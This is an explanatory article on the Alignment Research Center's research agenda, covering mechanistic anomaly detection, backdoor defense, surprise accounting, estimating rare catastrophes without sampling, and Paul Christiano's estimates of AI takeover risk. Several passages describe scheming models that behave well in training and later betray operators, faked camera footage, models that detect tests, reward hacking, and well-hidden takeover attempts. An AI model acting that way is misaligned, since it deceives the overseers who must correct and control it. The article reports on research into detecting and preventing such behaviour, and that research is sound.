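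If a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames of video, the footage looks normal, but the usual explanation for it fails because the atoms on the pedestal have changed. A detector that looks for unusual processing, rather than unusual inputs as ordinary anomaly detectors do, could in principle catch this theft even if nobody had anticipated the trick or labeled an example of it.

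A real network may have many mechanisms that produce the same picture, and some tampering may have slipped into the training data. ARC proposed choosing a small number ε, larger than the share of the training behavior that could be due to tampering. The detector would flag a new prediction if some part of the explanation covers at least 1 − ε of the training behavior but does not explain the prediction. This catches tampering because an explanation can omit the tampering mechanism and still cover nearly all the training data. It can also omit a rare but innocent mechanism, so there will be some false alarms.

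A more serious problem arises if the training data contains no attempted robberies and the AI later stops one with a clever new defense. Because the diamond is now safe for a new reason, the detector may flag the defense just as it would a faked picture. ARC's possible remedy is to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the AI defends the diamond, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is there, whereas a thief has to fool each of them separately. The detector could therefore look for where the causes of the two readings meet. ARC mostly set this idea aside until it knew what its explanations would look like.

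ARC recommended experimenting with backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker trains into a network and a particular trigger sets off. A detector is given an input and has to decide whether the backdoor caused the output. ARC's 2024 paper *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* models this as a mathematical game. An attacker changes what a function does on one randomly chosen trigger while leaving it almost unchanged elsewhere, and a defender has to recognize the trigger. The researchers proved that if a class of functions is efficiently learnable from examples, the defender can also win efficiently. For small decision trees, defense is even easier than learning. But for general circuits of reasonable size, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can scramble the circuit so that no efficient defense works. This rules out an efficient detector that works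 on every finished network, but not ARC's plan to build the explanation while the network trained.

Other researchers have tried simpler detectors on quirky models, which are trained to make mistakes for "Bob". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested detectors based on the models' internal features. They worked well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. These mixed results show that the task is hard, but they don't test ARC's approach, because the detectors did not use heuristic arguments.

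### Scoring explanations

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposed a score for explanations called surprise accounting. The score adds the surprise in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains in the behavior once the explanation is known, and a lower total is better. An event with probability 1/2ᵏ has k bits of surprise. The score is meant to rule out explanations that simply list every training input and what the network does with it, which would cover everything but be useless for a new input.

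ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. If each output is treated as a coin flip, the total surprise is 256 bits. Checking every combination makes the outputs unsurprising, but the check has 256 steps that each just happened to come out TRUE, so the total is still 256 bits. With an explanation based on how the gates are connected, the total was only 23 bits.

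The score could also help with failures too rare to observe. Suppose someone knows only that the circuit outputs TRUE at least 99% of the time. The best explanation of that weaker fact is probably still the 23-bit one, which implies that the circuit always outputs TRUE. Likewise, if tests suggest that a model misbehaves less than once in a million runs, the best explanation of that result might reveal the actual rate.

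Deciding what should count as surprising is difficult. ARC counted an OR gate as one bit of surprise because it imagined picking each gate at random from AND and OR, and a longer list of possible gates would have raised the count. An ARC researcher acknowledged that the choice of possible gates was somewhat arbitrary and that the underlying problem remained unresolved. In a large network, the choice could determine which explanation is judged best.

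### The no-coincidence conjecture

A scoring rule is of little use if some behaviors have no good explanation. ARC hopes that every behavior has one, because striking patterns in mathematics usually turn out to have reasons. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than 1, and mathematicians later found a heuristic argument for why. In early 2025, ARC proposed a precise version of its hope, called the computational no-coincidence conjecture. It started from a paper in which Timothy Gowers asked why mathematicians believe some unproved statements.

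It concerns reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Let C be such a circuit, taking 3n bits to 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and an advice string π of length polynomial in the size of C, such that:

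- for every C with property P, there is some π for which V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

For a random circuit, P would be an outrageous coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing an output that also does, so about 2ⁿ of them should. With n = 10, about 1,000 such inputs would be expected, but P means there are none. The advice string serves as the reason for the coincidence. Hilton stressed that a reason need not be a proof, and the conjecture doesn't assume any particular proof system. ARC's plan also requires finding the advice string in a reasonable time, which the conjecture doesn't guarantee.

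Dmitry Vaintrob, who had spent about three months at ARC on a work trial, came around to the research through this principle. He had thought ARC was forcing together two separate subjects, logic and statistics, but in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* (2025) he wrote that he had been wrong. Suppose a circuit never outputs 00000. The reason may be logical, for example if its last step always sets the final bit to 1. It may also be partly statistical. If the final bit depends on only three input bits, there are eight cases, and a random rule has a 1 in 256 chance of giving 1 in all of them, which is not astronomically small. A full account of such coincidences has to combine both kinds of reason, so Vaintrob thought there was a real theory to look for.

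Vaintrob did not think the approach would cover everything. Some true statements have no proof, and cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behavior from anyone without the secret key. He also called the twin-prime example largely a "red herring", since it doesn't show how the two kinds of reasoning would combine in a circuit. He wanted ARC to spend less effort on universal questions and more on particular systems, and he found its results too thin to show that the field was productive.

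### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

David Matolcsi worked on theory at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed in the plan. In the spring of 2025 he published three posts on the plan's obstacles, and ARC announced the posts on its website. He put the chance of the full plan working at about zero and reported that his colleagues usually said 10% to 20%. He admitted that he had never fully understood Christiano's and Xu's picture of the plan.

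He doubted that good explanations always exist. Even in mathematics, he and his colleagues had found no simple argument for the Hadamard conjecture, which most mathematicians believed. Networks trained on real data also reflect facts that nothing inside the network explains. GPT-2, for example, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appear together in its training text. An explanation has to include some of these facts, which ARC called empirical regularities, without explaining them. But if it can also include "the model behaves well when asked to" without explaining it, it will not reveal the deception it was meant to find.

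ARC hoped to build the explanation during training for an affordable share of the training budget, but the search could also prove too expensive. For example, a network might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity causes both. A search that rewards deeper explanations could then waste its budget rediscovering Newton's theory before it found anything relevant to safety. Matolcsi knew of no way to direct the search toward what the network had learned. If a company only wanted to retrain an old base model, ARC might also have missed the stage of training when it needed to start building the explanation.

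Even a good explanation of a model's behavior might not reveal that the model is misaligned. A scheming model that behaves well in training and later betrays its operators could be acting for the same reason both times, to gain power. A detector with a broad definition of "the same reason" will miss the betrayal, while one with a narrow definition will flag harmless novelties, such as a robber with a new kind of drill. ARC later proposed using the fact that partial tampering leaves sensor readings inconsistent. If the detector could remove some of an honest AI's actions, the AI's plan might fail, but the camera footage would still be consistent. Matolcsi pointed out that this approach fails when a robber is also attacking the cameras, because an honest AI that defends only half of them also leaves inconsistent footage.

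An ARC researcher replied in the comments that the strongest case for the work did not depend on this plan. The researcher argued that a formal framework for heuristic arguments would very likely be useful for something if ARC could develop it and convincingly apply it to neural networks. Matolcsi answered that even this more modest goal would require dealing with empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, the researcher agreed that any realistic alignment application would have to deal with them, but thought this would be easier once ARC had working explanations. That is a reasonable order for the research, but it does not answer the objection.

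ARC's answer became more definite in 2026, when a researcher who had returned to the organization wrote that it no longer planned to accept any logical fact without explanation. In chess, for example, an explanation should predict how much losing a queen lowers a given model's chances against a given opponent, more accurately than playing out a set of games would. Only facts about the outside data could go unexplained, and the method would favor simple ones. It could accept that "Obama" follows "Barack", but not that "this model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

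This is a better answer to Matolcsi's worry about where to draw the line, though the researcher acknowledged that it made the plan look much more ambitious and moved the difficulty to its earlier steps. It also makes failure easier to recognize, because ARC can't blame unexplained facts about the world if it fails to explain a network whose inputs follow a known mathematical rule.

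## Estimating a network's behavior without sampling

By 2025 ARC had spent about three years on heuristic arguments and still had no standard for judging whether an estimate was good enough. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), it adopted random sampling as that standard. Sampling, the method ARC hoped to replace, runs a network on many random inputs and averages the results. ARC's new goal was to work out a network's average behavior from its structure at least as accurately as sampling could in the same computing time.

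### Catastrophes too rare to sample

Suppose a developer has a program that reads a model's outputs and labels each one catastrophic or harmless. The developer could search for the kinds of input most likely to cause a catastrophe and train the model to make catastrophes on them less likely. Both steps require an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, and sampling takes far too long when catastrophes are rare. (A model cleverer than the labeling program might also fool it, a problem that ARC mostly left for later.)

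In ARC's example, the program reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold at once. Each holds in one case in a million, so the probability of all three is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single case, while estimating each condition's probability separately takes about a million runs, or 3 million in total. This shortcut works only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher, so the estimator needs a reason from the network's structure to treat them as independent.

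An experiment in 2024 had already shown that improved forms of sampling are hard to beat. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often small language models, transformers with one to four layers, would produce specific, very rare outputs. Some of their methods fitted a simple probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated to the rare cases. Others, a form of sampling, searched for inputs that produced the rare output and then corrected the estimate for the search. Both beat plain sampling, but the search methods did best, and they did not explain what happened inside the model.

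### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls its conjecture the matching sampling principle. If someone runs a network on 1/ε² random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. With ε = 0.01, that means 10,000 runs and a squared error of one ten-thousandth of the variance. ARC conjectures that every network architecture M has an estimator G that can match this. For any weights θ, there should be an explanation π, at most a constant multiple of the weights' length, such that for every ε:

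- G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network;
- G's squared error is no worse than sampling's on average, or E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]];
- G is mechanistic.

Here G estimates the network's average output over a random input x, given a second input c that ARC calls the context. Without c, the explanation could contain the network's average output, and G could copy it. But each context has its own average, and G has to do well on a randomly chosen context. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ averages, far too many for the explanation to list.

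ARC also has a "train and explain" version, which covers how to find the explanation. It pairs every training algorithm with an explaining algorithm that starts from the same random seed, follows each step of training and builds the explanation as the weights change. The explaining algorithm can use at most a constant multiple of the computing time spent on training. If it took as long as training, the total computing time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice to avoid catastrophe.

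ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces its answer from the network's structure and never assumes that unchecked cases resemble checked ones. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but someone checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and the network outputs 1 on all of them. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ, because the checks provide no structural reason to change the estimate of 0 for the remaining inputs. If the network does output 1 on every input, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, but the estimator can't give the right answer without that explanation.

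A mechanistic estimate counts only good behavior that has been explained. This helps with safety because a model that detects tests and behaves well on them would get a good score from sampling. However, an incomplete explanation can make the mechanistic estimate badly wrong.

ARC aims only to match sampling because some facts have no explanation. A circuit might depend on ten of its input bits and happen to output 1 in 49% of the 1,024 possible cases. No structure accounts for the 49%, so the estimator has to check the cases one by one and will do only a little better than sampling. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling even in cases like this to do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure, but the principle doesn't guarantee that.

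### Random networks

ARC began by estimating the chance that a random direction in a high-dimensional space lies within 90 degrees of every direction in a given random set. Each direction in the set defines a half-space, and the answer is the share of all directions that lie in every half-space. ARC represents each half-space as a function that equals 1 inside it and 0 outside, then multiplies the functions one at a time. After each multiplication, it replaces the result with the best-fitting polynomial of low degree, which keeps the calculation short. At the end, it computes the polynomial's average exactly. In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) used related methods to estimate how often random logical formulas are true.

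The next problem was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and replaces negative results with zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) used cumulant propagation, which had sometimes given impossible probabilities when ARC tried it on circuits in 2022. Cumulants are statistics such as the mean, variance and covariance, and higher ones measure how three or more quantities vary together.

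The inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so all their cumulants except the variances are zero. The algorithm uses these to calculate the cumulants of the first layer, then those of the second, and so on to the output, whose mean is the answer. For instance, if a neuron receives a standard normal value and replaces negatives with zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Deeper in the network, the values are no longer exactly normal or independent, so the algorithm also has to track higher cumulants. A larger computing budget lets it track more of them.

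The tests included networks 256 neurons wide with four hidden layers. Cumulant propagation outperformed sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer outputs.

But a random network has learned nothing, so it has no structure for an explanation to describe. This means π is empty in all these problems, and the results don't test ARC's claim that good explanations exist. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) compared the work to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimate as training changes the network, which Hilton expected to be much harder.

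### Networks that have learned something

ARC's first serious attempt at a trained network used a deliberately simple one, with a single very wide hidden layer and training that changed only the weights after it. Cumulant propagation can fail even on this network, because it drops the higher cumulants to save time and training may make those the largest. ARC's alternative approximates the network with a polynomial and stores the polynomial's coefficients in the explanation. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from those coefficients. By late 2025 ARC could do this by brute force when the hidden layer was far wider than the input, and was still looking for an efficient method for less extreme cases.

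AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks that ARC released, is a harder test. Each network has fewer than 1,500 parameters, roughly a billionth as many as the largest commercial models, and does a simple task such as finding the second-largest number in a list. Christiano's August post *Returning to ARC* explains why he came back to lead the organization (Christiano, 2026). In the comments, he wrote that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone".

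A commenter replied that he had calculated the accuracy of a 432-parameter AlgZoo network from its weights. He reported that his result, 95.3019%, matched the figure from sampling in every digit. Sampling has random error, so a perfect match may mean that both numbers came from the same inputs. He has kept the code private.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In June 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited outsiders to improve on ARC's estimates for random MLPs. The prizes eventually totaled $150,000. Entrants submitted programs that took a network's weights and estimated the average value of each neuron in the last layer within a fixed computing budget. The programs could use white-box methods, which exploit the weights, or black-box methods, which only run the network. ARC encouraged entrants to use AI. Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box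 Estimation Challenge* that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

In Phase 1, however, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and ARC had known that its own methods broke down as depth grew. For Phase 2, which closed on 17 October, the organizers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to help methods like cumulant propagation compete. This reduced the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks from ARC's own tests.

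The Phase 1 result for deep, narrow networks will therefore stand even if a mechanistic method wins Phase 2. The matching sampling principle is only that a good estimator exists, so the contest can't refute it, but Phase 1 suggests that nobody yet has one for such networks. AIcrowd has promised a report on the final ranking and the methods behind it. ARC also offered $30,000 for the most useful algorithmic ideas, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favored mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling.

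### A stronger conjecture fails

For about six months in 2026, ARC also worked on a stronger conjecture that would have made up for the missing definition of "mechanistic". After t samples, sampling's squared error is proportional to 1/t. The sum of these errors over every t is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite sum, which requires its error to fall slightly faster than 1/t. If this were true, AI systems could have looked for mechanistic estimators using a precise criterion, that the sum be finite.

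*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the conjecture just as ARC was about to publish. The counterexample disproves one version of the conjecture and makes the main version very likely false, but it does not refute the matching sampling principle. ARC had found estimators with a finite sum for several problems, including random logical formulas. Even for these problems, a finite sum was an imperfect substitute for the missing definition, because methods that replace random inputs with evenly spread ones often achieve it without being mechanistic.

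The project took about a person-year. Hilton and colleagues called it a strategic mistake even given what they knew at the time, because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, so that it can use more capable AI systems when they arrive.

### From estimates to training

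ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives one researcher's account of how developers would eventually use the estimates to make a model safe. A program would monitor training, detect structure as it formed in the weights and add it to the explanation. The estimator would combine the explanation with a description of the inputs the model will receive and calculate the probability of a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model to lower that probability, without having to observe a catastrophe in testing.

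Most of this does not exist yet. ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial example of turning learned structure into an explanation, and the researcher wrote that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC would still use samples to learn facts about the outside world, such as how often people ask for homework help. The researcher justified this by saying that training has shaped the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while the world's data has mostly not been shaped this way.

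Mechanistic anomaly detection, once ARC's main answer to the vault problem, has become an optional part of its agenda. The researcher could not say even roughly how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could. ARC had also recently spent very little time on what behavior to reward, which the researcher considered the most neglected part of the agenda.

### Christiano's two bets

Christiano returned to ARC because he wanted a backup in case current methods fail. He estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control would break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work from an AI system without it taking over. He expected different methods to fail together. Very capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers adjusted the details, and people might become unable to recognize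 a malicious action even when someone pointed it out. Better tests would reveal the problem without fixing it, and slowing development would probably delay the problem by months or years, but somebody would still have to find another method.

ARC's alternative depends on two assumptions. The first, which motivates the no-coincidence conjecture, is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. Christiano thinks this is very likely because he sees neural networks as more complicated versions of systems that people have already explained. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he thinks is less likely than not. Mathematicians have found thousands of patterns by hand and reliably explained them the same way, so he hopes that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains networks, can also find explanations for the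 behavior it produces. But mathematicians tend to work on patterns simple enough for a person to notice, so their record is weak evidence about how hard it would be to explain a network with trillions of weights.

He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Including smaller benefits, he estimated that ARC's next few years of work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach was going to fail, he thought there was a significant chance that ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months.

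In an interview Dwarkesh Patel published on 16 November 2026, Christiano was more worried about timing and gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. According to Patel's summary, he thinks that better graders and fixes for reward hacks, where a model cheats to get a high score, will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AI systems will solve the problem during a period of very fast progress. Those odds are compatible with the August figure of 20–30%, which was the chance of existing methods failing altogether. The timeline is harder to reconcile with ARC's plan, since a superintelligence could arrive before ARC knows whether its approach works.

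### Objections to the plan

One commenter on the August post argued that current methods already fail to align current models, so giving them a 70–80% chance of lasting until superhuman AI made no sense. Christiano answered that existing systems won't take over and that developers could push existing methods much harder. He conceded that this was one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. If the methods can work in principle, a takeover might still happen because developers apply them badly, and new theory would do little to prevent that.

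Another commenter asked why a model that games its tests would not learn to game the explanation too. The reply was that a score based on how the model computes its answers might catch a model that only imitates good behavior in training, while a score based on behavior can't. ARC would still have to check its algorithm against a model deliberately trying to get a good score.

The most basic objection was that explaining a computation does not settle what people want from it. Whether an employee did what a manager wanted can depend on the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, and the effects on other people. The commenter argued that even a complete explanation of a model's weights would not answer such questions.

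Christiano's replies to other readers partly address this. The estimator would not need a concept of what a model is trying to do. It would give a chess program a lower probability of winning in games where the program was not trying. Similarly, developers could ask how likely something would be to look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and the probability should jump when the model begins a takeover attempt. Developers can recognize many catastrophes without a complete theory of what humans want. But this method would miss a takeover so well hidden that an investigation found nothing, just as the vault's owner misses a theft hidden by faked footage. To catch such a takeover, ARC would need a way to refer to the diamond itself rather than the picture of it, and Christiano wrote that his ideas for this were "far from a complete story".
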